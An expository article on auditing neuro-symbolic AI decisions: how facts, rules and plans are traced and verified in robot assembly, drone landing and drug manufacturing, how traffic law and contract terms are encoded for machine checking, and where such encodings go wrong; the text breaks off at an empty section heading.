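# Auditing neuro-symbolic decisions: checking automated plans against safety, regulatory and contractual rules

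## How a neuro-symbolic system reaches a decision, and what an auditor can inspect

A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with explicit rules. The networks turn raw input (camera images, sensor signals, text) into short statements about the world, and the rules use those statements to determine what the system may do. Engineers propose or build such systems for work where mistakes have serious consequences and someone is likely to ask for the reasons behind a decision, such as assembling car parts, choosing a spot for a drone to land, or handling defects in a drug factory.

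The symbolic and neural halves come from rival traditions in artificial intelligence. Symbolic programs work on discrete items that people can read, such as names, logical formulas and if-then rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could list the rules that had led it to a diagnosis. But such programs were brittle and could not learn from pictures or sound, which neural networks can do. A neural network is a long series of numerical operations, and training adjusts their parameters on examples until the outputs are correct. What the network has learned is spread across millions or even trillions of numbers, so it is hard to extract a rule from them. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that try to combine the two approaches, 123 of which build the symbols into the running system itself. They caution that symbolic form alone does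 not make a system understandable, since a rule set can grow too large for anyone to follow.

### From sensor to record

The neural part, called the *perception module*, outputs *facts*, which are statements that the rest of the system takes as true, such as "hole A has an M3 thread". Each symbol needs a *grounding*, a link to the thing in the world that it should name. If that link is wrong, the system applies its rules correctly but to the wrong object.

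The *symbolic layer* holds facts and rules in a form that people can read and programs can check. Most rules begin as ordinary sentences in a manual, statute or contract, and someone must write a machine-checkable version, called the *encoding*. Given the facts, the encoded rules and a goal, the system draws up a *plan*, an ordered list of actions. An action may have *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *invariants*, which must hold the whole time it runs. A *plan checker* tests the whole plan against the rules in advance. A *runtime gate* tests each action when the system proposes it, because conditions may have changed since the plan was checked. The system then acts and stores an *audit trail*, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct the decision. A good trail includes the *provenance* of each fact and rule, meaning its source, version and time.

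Real systems merge some of these stages or leave them out. The path is much the same when the input is text. In *CPUNeSy* (2026), a language model maps source documents to facts and if-then rules, and the system checks each candidate's type and whether the source supports it. If the checked source contains p and the rule "if p then q", the system may derive q, and it attaches a *certificate* that names p and the rule. A certificate is evidence that a small independent program can check. An auditor therefore doesn't have to trust the language model for the step from p to q, but still has to trust or check it for p.

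### A robot fastens a screw

Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, work one case through in detail. The three are researchers at Bosch, and their robot has to drive a screw into a threaded hole on an assembly line. Cameras on its wrist and overhead supply colour and depth, and other sensors measure force and joint position. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and answers in words, names the objects and estimates their properties. The factory's design file and production system supply the rest. Almost every fact arrives with a source and a confidence between 0 and 1:

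| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screw 12 is a screw | vision model | 0.93 |
| Screw 12 has an M3 thread | vision model | 0.70 |
| Screw 12 is 10 mm long | vision model | 0.65 |
| Hole A is a threaded hole | vision model | 0.88 |
| Hole A has an M3 thread | design file | 1.00 |
| Hole A is in the aluminium alloy Al6061 | design file | 1.00 |
| Tool 1 is a screwdriver | vision model | 0.91 |
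| Tool 1 is a Phillips driver | vision model | 0.82 |

(M3 is a metric thread with a nominal diameter of three millimetres.) The rules come from a knowledge base. An M3 hole takes an M3 screw. An M3 screw with a Phillips head needs a Phillips driver. The robot may tighten only if the threads match, and the greatest permitted torque, or twisting force, comes from a table with one entry for each pair of thread size and material. The planner sends three queries to this knowledge base. Screw 12 and hole A are compatible; the required tool is a Phillips driver; and the maximum torque for hole A, looked up under M3 and Al6061, is 0.6 newton-metres (Nm). The plan follows:

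1. Pick up screw 12.
2. Align it with hole A.
3. Insert it.
4. Tighten it, with the invariant that the torque never exceeds 0.6 Nm.
5. Verify the torque.

The system checks all five actions against the constraints before any of them reaches the controller. During tightening, a further limit applies to how steeply the torque rises as the screw turns. A steep rise suggests that the screw has gone in crooked and is cutting across the thread. The robot then backs the screw out, realigns it and tries again. If that fails, it escalates the problem.

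An auditor can see from this record that the limit of 0.6 Nm rests only on entries from the design file and the table, so a mistake by the vision model about the screw's thread cannot change it. Permission to tighten the screw does depend on the vision model, because the thread match compares the design file's M3 with the vision model's M3, which has a confidence of only 0.70. The tool rule applies to screws with a Phillips head, but none of the facts that Wickramarachchi and colleagues list gives the head type of screw 12, so the answer "Phillips driver" depends on something outside the list. In a real audit, this gap would be a finding. Such a finding would be much harder to make in a single network trained to go straight from pictures to motor commands.

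The case is only an illustration. The Bosch researchers report no trials, so it gives no evidence of how often the vision model misreads a thread or how often the plan succeeds.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a similar system, which picks landing sites for drones. A small neural network divides the camera image into regions and labels them as surfaces such as grass, water or paved area. Ordinary geometry code then works out shapes and distances, and a fixed set of rules infers which regions are hazardous. In 61 of 72 simulated scenes, the system chose a point inside the zone that human annotators had marked as safe. The best of four rival methods did so in 57, and a vision-language model that picked a site and gave its reasons in prose did so in 37. On a small onboard computer, the rules took 20 of the 1,043 milliseconds spent on each frame, or 1.9%, and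 nearly all the rest went into producing the facts the rules use. Most of the system's failures seem to come from errors in those facts. In one scene, the network labelled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area, and the rules ran correctly on those labels.

### What an audit asks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the largest AI developers, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. The audit should provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. The proposal separates verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures how a system behaves. An audit of the screw robot would need both to verify claims, such as that the torque stayed under 0.6 Nm on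 a given day, and to evaluate behaviour, such as the share of threads that the vision model reads correctly.

The audit described here covers one decision or a batch of them, rather than a whole company. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an auditor needs from a system into traceability, verification and correction.

Traceability means an auditor can reconstruct the chain that led to a decision. For the 0.6 Nm limit, that chain consists of two entries from the design file and one row of a table.

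Verification means proving that the system follows a rule. Guo and colleagues use the word for a proof that covers every possible input, not only the tested cases. Checking that one five-step plan respects one torque limit is far easier, and it may be enough for a dispute about that plan.

Correction means changing what the system does without retraining the network. In the Bosch example, repeated cross-threading could lead to a proposal to lower the limit in the table from 0.60 to 0.55 Nm. An expert reviews the change, and later plans use the new limit. When a decision affects a person, correction usually starts with a challenge, and explicit rules let that person dispute a specific fact or the reading of a specific rule.

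The survey also criticises governance standards, mainly the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It says that both check whether an organisation has processes for managing risk, but neither checks individual decisions. A factory could therefore pass such a review even if its robot overtightens screws. The criticism is fair, but auditors still need to review processes. Proof that the robot followed the torque table does not show that the table is right, so an auditor also has to examine how engineers set and revise its entries.

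### Where the rules sit

Systems called "neuro-symbolic" differ widely in what they give an auditor to inspect. The auditor mainly needs to find out what the rules do when the system makes a decision.

In the Bosch and drone designs, the network supplies facts and the rules make the decision. An auditor can inspect everything after the network's output. Guo and colleagues rate such pipelines high on traceability and correction but low on verification, because nobody can guarantee that the perception module will label things correctly in all conditions. The low rating applies to the whole system, and an auditor can still verify the rules separately. Guo and colleagues give their highest verification rating to designs in which a symbolic solver controls the process and a network only suggests where to search, as in the geometry prover AlphaGeometry. A bad suggestion can prevent the solver from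 finding a solution, but cannot make it accept a false proof. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

Rules can also decide which steps are available while a neural network does the work within each step. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose this for quality management in drug manufacture. When a batch goes wrong, a formal process model determines that the next step is to classify the severity. A language model reads the reports and returns "minor", "major" or "critical". A checking layer accepts only those three values and tests the rule that "critical" triggers a notice to the regulator. The system cannot skip a step or an approval, but the language model can still classify a critical fault as minor. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev present the proposal as a research agenda and say that its feasibility remains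 to be shown.

Other designs use rules to filter a network's proposed actions, allowing, blocking or replacing each one. Shielding does this for agents that learn by trial and error, and AgentSpec does it for agents built on language models, checking each action against written constraints before it runs. The auditor gets a record that the action broke no encoded rule, but no explanation of why the network proposed it. Rombach and colleagues object that guardrails catch violations without structurally preventing them, and that in a regulated industry, a violation detected after the fact is already a finding against the company. This objection is stronger against monitors that check finished work than against gates that block an action before it runs.

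Finally, some systems use rules only in training. The usual recipe minimises L + λL_sym, where L is the ordinary training error, L_sym is a penalty for breaking the rules, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Afterwards the network runs alone. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use a toy rule for a car that shows the difference:

(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward

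Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "the light is green" a probability of 0.9, "the road is clear" 0.8 and "the car moves forward" 0.7, and treats the three as independent. Only one combination breaks the rule: green, clear and not forward. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, which leaves 0.784 for the combinations that obey. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that share, −ln 0.784, or about 0.24. Training pushes the figure down, but nothing forces it to zero. A layer that enforces the rule at prediction time sets the 0.216 to zero and divides everything else by 0.784, so that "green, clear, forward" rises from 0.504 to about 0.643 and the forbidden combination cannot come out at all. (The paper glosses the rule as meaning that the car *can* move forward. The formula actually forbids it to stay put, which shows how easily an encoding slips away from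 its wording.)

In tests with the correct rules, the penalty alone raised the share of predictions that obeyed them from 0.65 to 0.81 on a road-scene task, from 0.11 to 0.23 on sudoku, and from 0.06 to 0.88 on a task about sushi preferences. Training on rules can therefore help a great deal, but nearly one in five road-scene predictions still broke them. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to each prediction step. Stan and colleagues likewise reserve the words "by-construction" for hard constraints. When rules are used only in training, the system does not check them at run time, so the auditor has no record of a check and must rely on test statistics. An engineer could still use the encoded rule as a gate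 on the finished network.

### Traces and explanations written afterwards

A trace lists steps that the computation took. For one scene in the drone tests, the trace showed that the rule against landing near a person fired in nine frames, with an average weight of 0.89, and the rule about nearby obstacles fired in four, with an average weight of 0.91. An engineer who finds a rule's required distance too strict can edit the rule and rerun the scene.

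An explanation produced afterwards is less closely tied to the decision. The popular methods LIME and SHAP approximate the network around a single prediction with a simpler model and report which inputs influenced that prediction most. Guo and colleagues call the difference between this account and the real computation a "fidelity gap". Rombach and colleagues point out that the reasons a language model gives for its own answer may also not reflect what happened inside the model. In the drug-factory case, an auditor therefore has to work with both kinds of evidence. The process model shows why the severity check happened when it did, and the checking layer's log shows whether the answer met the formal constraints. The auditor can only reconstruct how the language model arrived at "minor", and Rombach and colleagues want audit reports to label that part as a reconstruction.

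Even a perfect trace goes back only as far as the facts the rules used. When an auditor follows the screw robot's permission to tighten back to its origin, the last entry is "M3, vision model, 0.70". A neural network produced that entry, and the trace does not show how.

### Safety, regulatory and contractual rules

The rules in the symbolic layer come from different sources, and different people may complain when the system breaks one. A safety rule protects people or equipment, for example by limiting the torque on hole A to 0.6 Nm. A regulatory rule comes from a public authority or a standard the industry must follow. In drug manufacture, for example, the person who investigates a fault may not approve the resulting corrective action. A contractual rule binds only the parties who agreed to it. It might require a supplier to deliver replacement parts within ten working days of an order.

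Some of these rules are easier to encode than others. The torque limit is already a numerical comparison. The approval rule requires data on who did what, under which name and in which role. The delivery term requires a calendar, a starting event, and some agreement between buyer and supplier on what counts as delivered.

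## Writing safety and regulatory rules in a form a machine can check

Some traffic rules, like torque limits, are numeric and easy to encode. In Austria, a driver who overtakes a cyclist outside a built-up area must leave at least two metres to the side, according to the government guide *Safety distance* (oesterreich.gv.at). Other rules in the guide depend on judgement. For example, a driver may pass only if this neither endangers nor obstructs other road users, and no sensor measures obstruction.

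Makers of automated vehicles must deal with both. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that type approval (official permission to sell a vehicle model) in the European Union depends on this compliance.

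Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) shows most of the difficulties of writing rules that a machine can check. It says a driver must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. A program that checks this needs definitions of "vehicle" and "ahead", a way to describe events over time, a number for "far enough", and a way to handle the exceptions that "generally" allows, and no single formal language is best at all four.

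### Choosing a formal language

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between named things, such as "car 7 is a lorry", "car 7 is in lane 2" and "lane 2 is left of lane 1". If-then rules add links. For example, if car 7 is in the same lane as the automated car and further along the road, then car 7 is ahead of it. This form suits definitions and categories. Once an engineer has entered that every lorry is a vehicle, all rules about vehicles also cover lorries. The program can also list the facts and rules behind each conclusion. Wyner and Sartor propose using language models to translate traffic rules into Logical English, a restricted English that a computer can run. Someone must then catch the models' mistakes.

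If-then rules of this sort mostly describe a single moment. For rules about a stretch of time, engineers use *temporal logic*, which tests a formula against a *trace*, a sequence of recorded or planned states. The basic version, linear temporal logic (LTL), deals with order:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p ("globally") | p holds at every step | the car stays below the speed limit |
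| F p ("finally") | p holds now or at some later step | the car comes to a standstill |
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step | the brake lights are on one step later |
| p U q ("until") | p holds until q becomes true | the car waits until the light is green |
| O p ("once") | p holds now or held at some earlier step | another car has cut in |

Operators can be nested, so F G p means that p becomes true at some point and stays true. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so F[0,3] p requires p to be true at some point within three seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the operators to measured quantities such as speed and distance, and yields a number for how far a car is from breaking a rule or how badly it has broken it. An optimiser needs a number to improve, and standard LTL gives only true or false. Most automated-vehicle planners that use temporal logic use MTL or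 STL, according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026).

An auditor should check how much time a formula covers. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a version of LTL for finite traces to check driving manoeuvres proposed by a language model. "Always" then means until the end of the planning horizon, which was 2.5 seconds in the case study. A separate fail-safe manoeuvre has to cover whatever comes later. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a short horizon misses. A car overtaking a long lorry can obey every rule within its horizon and still reach a no-overtaking sign with no room to move back.

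A temporal formula separates traces that obey a rule from traces that don't. It has no built-in notion of a duty or a permission. *Deontic logic* adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and can therefore express what a driver must do after breaking a duty. *Defeasible logic* deals with exceptions. Its rules hold by default, and a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one:

- Rule 1: a driver must keep a safe distance.
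- Rule 2: a driver does not yet have to do so just after another car has cut in.
- Rule 2 defeats rule 1.

In ordinary temporal logic, engineers write the exception into the condition of rule 1 and must rewrite the formula each time a court recognises another exception. In defeasible logic, they add the exception as a separate rule and state which rule takes priority. This keeps the layout of a statute, where an exception is often in a different paragraph from the rule it limits. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) mentions earlier work on overtaking rules from Queensland that handles exceptions and conflicts through such priorities. However, a standard defeasible logic doesn't give a planner a distance to the nearest violation.

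Engineers can combine formal languages, as Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did for German motorway rules in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). They put terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of" into an ontology, a formal vocabulary like the one behind a knowledge graph, and used those terms in rules with temporal operators.

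### The safe-distance rule

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions to encode rules for motorways. Huang and colleagues reuse their safe-distance rule. A car must keep a safe distance from the cars ahead in its lane. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car behind must restore the distance within a set time, t_c, counted from the start of the cut-in. Slightly simplified, the STL version is:

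G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, t_c](a cut-in starts) ⇒ safe distance )

The O term is true if a cut-in started within the last t_c seconds, and the "not" in front of it suspends the duty for that long. Halder and colleagues set t_c to ten steps of 0.2 seconds, or two seconds. The sentence in the StVO has the word "generally" but no reference to cut-ins or a number of seconds.

The formula is also looser than the wording it encodes. It does not constrain the gap during the two seconds, so a car could move even closer and still satisfy it, provided the gap was long enough at the end. A separate rule against collisions has to cover that period.

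For "safe distance", Lin and colleagues use a formula that compares where the two cars would stop:

required gap = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, t is its reaction time, and a is its braking deceleration. The front car has speed u and braking deceleration b. Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s and the front car at 25 m/s, the reaction time is 0.3 s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 9 m before it starts to brake and another 56.25 m while braking. The front car travels 39.06 m while braking. The required gap is 9 + 56.25 − 39.06 = 26.2 m, so a rear car that leaves a gap of 24 m breaks the rule by 2.2 m.

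The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Lin and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s² for their own car. With those values for the rear car and everything else unchanged, the required gap becomes 12 + 75 − 39.06 = 47.9 m. Section 4(1) contains no number to settle whether 26 or 48 metres is right. Westhofen and colleagues could define "large enough" only in part, because the stopping distance also depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature.

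### Robustness: by how much a car meets or breaks a rule

The shortfall of 2.2 m is an example of *robustness*, the margin by which a car meets or breaks a rule. For the safe-distance rule, it is the actual gap minus the required gap, so a negative value means a violation. Suppose the rear car now brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², while the front car holds its speed:

| Time | Rear car's speed | Gap | Required gap | Robustness |
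|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30.0 m/s | 24.0 m | 26.2 m | −2.2 m |
| 0.4 s | 29.0 m/s | 22.2 m | 22.2 m | 0.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 27.5 m/s | 20.3 m | 16.5 m | +3.8 m |
| 2.0 s | 25.0 m/s | 19.0 m | 7.5 m | +11.5 m |

The gap shrinks by five metres, but the required gap shrinks much faster, because it depends mainly on the difference in speed. If the front car cut in at time zero, the rear car complied with the rule. Without a cut-in, the rear car broke the rule for the first 0.4 seconds.

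STL computes the robustness of a whole formula from its parts. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value over the trace, and "eventually" takes the highest. Without the exception, the trace in the table therefore scores −2.2 m, its lowest value.

Scoring a violation by its worst moment hides how long it lasted. Halder and colleagues compare two paths around a broken-down car that go equally far out of the lane. Only one path returns to the lane, but the usual measure gives both the same score. Their own measure adds a term for duration. Averaging over time can also help, but some averaging measures average across rules as well. In one of their examples, a rule broken by 100 and another barely met, at 0.1, combine to about −50, which makes a serious violation look half as bad.

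Robustness is also calculated as if the input data were correct. A margin of +0.5 m is weak evidence of compliance if the distance sensor can be off by a metre. Margins for speed and distance rules are in different units, so an engineer has to put them on a common scale before comparing them.

### When rules conflict

In the case study by Lin and colleagues, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s, too fast to brake smoothly if the car ahead stopped suddenly. It could keep the safe distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbids "without reason". The language model had suggested three manoeuvres. Two would have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in lane, would not, but it could not satisfy all the traffic rules. The system fell back on its fail-safe manoeuvre and braked to a standstill.

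Lin and colleagues define braking as justified when the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. This definition is convenient, but it makes every emergency stop legal, even one triggered by a false alarm. An auditor who looked only for violations of the encoded rule would never find such a stop.

Possible conflicts between rules soon become too numerous for engineers to write an exception for each, so a common alternative is to rank the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes such a ranking, called a *rulebook*, as a way to choose the lesser evil, such as crossing a line to avoid an obstacle. With a complete ranking, the planner first finds the plans that break the top rule least. It then narrows these to the plans that break the second rule least, and so on down the list. This is called a lexicographic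 order because dictionaries sort words the same way.

Halder and colleagues illustrate the method with a broken-down car that blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Each violation gets a whole-number level, with 0 for none:

| Plan | Collision | Lost progress | Out of lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
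| Pass and stay partly out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass and stay further out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score joins the levels into one binary number, with one digit for collisions, three for progress and two for the lane. The best plan scores 0 001 01, which is 5, and the plan that collides scores 1 100 00, which is 48. Higher-ranked rules occupy the higher digits, so no loss of progress can outweigh a collision. A weighted sum guarantees this only if someone chooses the weights very carefully.

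If the planner compared exact values instead of whole-number levels, a difference of 0.001 on one rule would override a difference of 98 on the next. With levels, it can treat speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h as the same. However, it may also pick a plan that breaks a higher rule slightly more, as long as the level stays the same.

Halder and colleagues tested the method with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with the standard approach, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while it optimises the next. Their method took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the standard approach, which also found no usable plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. When the standard approach did find a plan, the two methods' plans were almost equally good. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because both methods used a solver that tries random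 plans, and the standard approach must discard every plan that misses the fixed values. The simulated car replans every 0.2 seconds, so 0.38 seconds is still too long, even on the powerful workstation used in the test. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real road.

The ranking deserves as much attention as the speed. Among the 12 rules, staying in lane comes sixth and giving way at junctions seventh, so a car that had to break one of these two, and could avoid a collision either way, would fail to give way rather than leave its lane. Many drivers would choose the opposite. In the much shorter ranking by Huang and colleagues, the safe distance comes first, the no-overtaking sign second and the ban on driving faster than traffic to the left third. They justify this order by the danger involved, which is reasonable, but the order is still their own judgement.

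Some rulebooks leave certain rules unranked. This is more faithful to the law where the law does not rank them, but the planner may then have several plans and no basis for choosing between them.

German law offers little support for deliberate traffic violations. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that German regulations require both safety and traffic flow, which nobody can fully guarantee at once. The law also requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to be able to comply with traffic rules by itself. Read literally, this means a system could lose its permit after a single violation. Section 1 of the StVO requires all road users to be careful and considerate, which gives human drivers room for judgement, but a developer who relies on it takes a legal risk. A planner that crosses a line to get past a broken-down car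 may therefore lack clear legal cover, even if a sensible driver would do the same. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve each such manoeuvre, with a fail-safe manoeuvre as the alternative.

### Terms that have no fixed boundary

"Generally", "without reason", "reasonable" and "without hindering others" are *open-textured* terms, meaning that nobody can settle in advance every case they cover. Such terms are common in traffic law. Westhofen and colleagues found more than 160 StVO rules relevant to motorways and encoded 111 of them; most of the others were definitions. They could encode only 62% of the 111 completely. The difficulty came from fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms in the rules, which they could not fully define. About half of these were vague legal concepts. *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)*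 (Schmid, Schallau and colleagues, 2025) also reports vague wording and missing quantities, and recommends that legislators write future rules with automated checking in mind.

One option is to write the rule as a numeric threshold. In Germany, heavy lorries on motorways must keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle in front. trans.info reports a case in which a lorry driver left less than ten metres at over 50 km/h, and a program could detect that violation by subtraction. But a numeric rule can still require judgement. Austria sets a minimum distance for overtaking cyclists, but cars overtaking at up to 30 km/h may leave less room if road safety allows it.

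A list of cases is closer to the way lawyers reason. For example, the motorway rule against driving faster than the traffic to the left has an exception for queues, slow-moving traffic and congestion, and an engineer can define each of these. However, the list may omit a case that a court would accept. This exception also applies only if the car drives "slightly" faster, so the engineer still needs a number to define "slightly".

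The third option is to refer the question to a person. In driving, this has to happen before or after the trip, because nobody can rule on the meaning of "generally" in the half-second before a car brakes. Westhofen and colleagues made later referral easier by encoding many rules twice. One version detects when a car has surely obeyed the rule, and the other detects when it has surely broken it. Both versions of the safe-distance rule exempt convoys. The version for sure violations also requires a speed above 10 m/s, because cars drive close together when they start up after a wait in traffic. A car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 30 m/s has surely broken the rule. At 8 m/s, neither version gives a verdict, and a lawyer can review the case. This represents doubtful cases more honestly than a single threshold does, but it helps only if someone has time to review them.

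Who can choose among these options depends on how binding the choice must be. A legislature or ministry can set a legally binding number. A court can decide what a term meant in a particular dispute, and an approval authority can accept or refuse a manufacturer's reading. Engineers and their lawyers can only propose a reading, which a court may later reject. The parties to a contract, however, can agree on a number themselves. In the project by Westhofen and colleagues, legal experts supplied the definitions. In research prototypes, engineers often pick values such as a reaction time of 0.4 seconds because the program won't run without one.

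Observed behaviour can't replace this authority. Lin and colleagues left the encoded traffic rules out of one series of tests because earlier work had shown that many of the recorded human drivers broke them. Either the encoding was too strict or the drivers were careless, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell which. The provenance record for each threshold should therefore state who chose it and on what legal basis.

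### Machine-readable traffic law in industry

Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts maker Forvia Hella, is developing a similar commercial product called the "Traffic Rules Engine". It presented the idea at a trade show in 2024 and has since worked on it with the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. According to FORVIA HELLA (2025), the module uses sensor and map data to check whether an automated vehicle complies with the traffic law and case law of the country where it drives, and also assesses planned manoeuvres.

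In 2026 Ignite announced a collaboration with Oxford Semantic Technologies, the Samsung-owned maker of RDFox, a knowledge-graph database with a rule engine. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports that the software runs in simulation and links written traffic laws to the vehicle's decisions. Ignite's chief technology officer, Felix Kortmann, claims that it gives manufacturers "deterministic evidence" of safe and lawful behaviour for European type approval and reduces the need to code rules by hand for each market. In the abstract for a November 2026 conference talk, Kortmann also claims that the system evaluates the rules while the car drives, handles ambiguity systematically, resolves conflicts deterministically, and documents compliance with proof trees and decision logs.

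These are company claims, and neither the news report nor the abstract gives a count of encoded rules, an error rate or an independent test. The claim about proof trees is the most credible, because rule engines are well suited to producing them. "Deterministic" means only that the same facts and rules always lead to the same answer, which can still be wrong. An engine set up with the wrong reaction time will approve the same unsafe gap every time. To judge the product, an approval authority would need to see how Ignite defined the vague terms, how it ranked the rules, and which lawyers or officials agreed to both.

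## Turning contract terms into constraints on a plan

Contracts are easier to encode than traffic law in one respect, because the parties can agree on what a vague term means. They are harder in other ways, because the parties amend them, spread the terms over several documents, limit a term to one site or season, and often agree in advance what a breach will cost.

### Obligations, powers and payable breaches

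An *obligation* is a duty to do something when certain conditions hold. A *power* is a right to change another party's legal position. Symboleo, a contract language described in *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024), lists the two separately and writes each in if-then form. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models* (Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two concepts to analyse the terms of service for a digital coin. Those terms give the issuer the power to block a user's address, after which the user may no longer send coins.

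If a supplier *must* ship 250 units a month, the buyer can count on them. If the supplier *may* cap shipments at 250, no cap exists until the supplier imposes one, but a plan that needs 400 units depends on the supplier choosing not to.

Amendments can remove a rule as well as change it. In a sample construction contract in *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), a 2020 clause requires Grade 25 concrete for all permanent structures. A 2022 amendment deletes that clause and requires Grade 30 waterproof concrete for permanent *underground* structures. The new clause sets no grade for a permanent wall above ground. A program that searches for "permanent concrete structures" will still find the deleted clause and may apply it.

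Contracts also differ from safety rules in what follows a breach. A contract often sets a price for late delivery, but no payment makes it acceptable for the screw robot to exceed its torque limit. *Note and Comment* quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. Even lawyers who reject this view accept that many breaches end in a payment. Under the General Court of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Section 2-718*, a buyer and seller may fix damages in advance, but an unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty.

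An engineer who encodes "deliver within ten days" as a hard constraint makes the contract stricter than it is. If the supplier cannot meet the deadline, the planner will find no valid plan, even though the supplier could deliver late and pay for the delay. A remedy can also change later duties. The negotiated contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) include clauses that deduct a shortfall from the next payment, add it to the next delivery, or let the seller substitute goods of equal value. But once the model includes the price of a breach, a planner that only minimises cost will choose the breach whenever it is cheaper. The company's managers should decide whether to treat its partners this way, and an auditor should look for a record of that decision.

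### From clause to constraint

Agarwal (2026), in *Contract2Plan*, describes a design in which a language model reads procurement documents and an optimisation program plans the orders. Agarwal follows an invented but typical addendum through the system. It covers one electronic part, delivered to one site, from 1 May 2025:

| Term | Addendum No. 3 |
|---|---|
| Minimum order | 150 units per order line |
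| Volume condition | once volume in a quarter reaches 600 units, the minimum is 100 for later orders in that quarter |
| Delivery time | 6 weeks, or 10 weeks for orders placed from 1 August to 31 October |
| Price per unit | $12.00 for 100–149 units, $11.30 for 150–299, $10.90 for more than 300 |
| Allocation | the supplier may cap shipments at 250 units a month |

The system first searches the documents for relevant clauses, both by exact wording and by meaning, so that a search for "MOQ" (minimum order quantity) also finds "minimum purchase". It records the document, version and position of each passage. The search can go wrong if the system splits a long document and separates a clause from the heading that limits it to one site.

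The language model then fills in a form with typed fields, such as a whole number for the minimum order and a date for the start of validity. Each field needs a unit, any conditions, a confidence score and a pointer to the evidence. A field without evidence cannot affect the plan. Ordinary code converts the units. If the planner works in months, the code must round a six-week delivery time up to two months, because rounding down to one would make the plan rely on parts that haven't arrived.

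Agarwal's sample output shows why an auditor should compare the extracted fields with the contract text. The price list has no price for exactly 300 units, since one bracket ends at 299 and the next covers "more than 300". The extracted record sets the threshold at 300 and the price at $10.90. This may be what the parties meant, but it is an interpretation, and it changes the price of a 300-unit order by $120. The record also turns the supplier's power to cap shipments into a fixed cap of 250, which is a cautious assumption for planning but misstates the contract.

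Next, the system has to settle conflicts between documents. Suppose the master agreement sets the minimum at 100 units and the addendum sets it at 150. Agarwal lists three grounds for preferring one text: a newer effective date, explicit amending words, and the type of document, where a signed addendum outranks a master agreement, which outranks an email. Applying these strictly in the listed order would be a mistake, because a newer email would then override a signed addendum.

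A contract may also contain its own order of precedence, which the system should apply first. Many US federal contracts include a standard clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *52.215-8 Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997). It ranks the schedule, which lists items and prices, first and the technical specifications last. According to the law firm Cohen Seglias, a US appeals court held that such a clause settles even an obvious conflict, so a bidder need not report it beforehand. Unlike a traffic rulebook, which ranks valid rules by importance, an order of precedence determines which text is the valid rule.

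### Checking an order of 120 units

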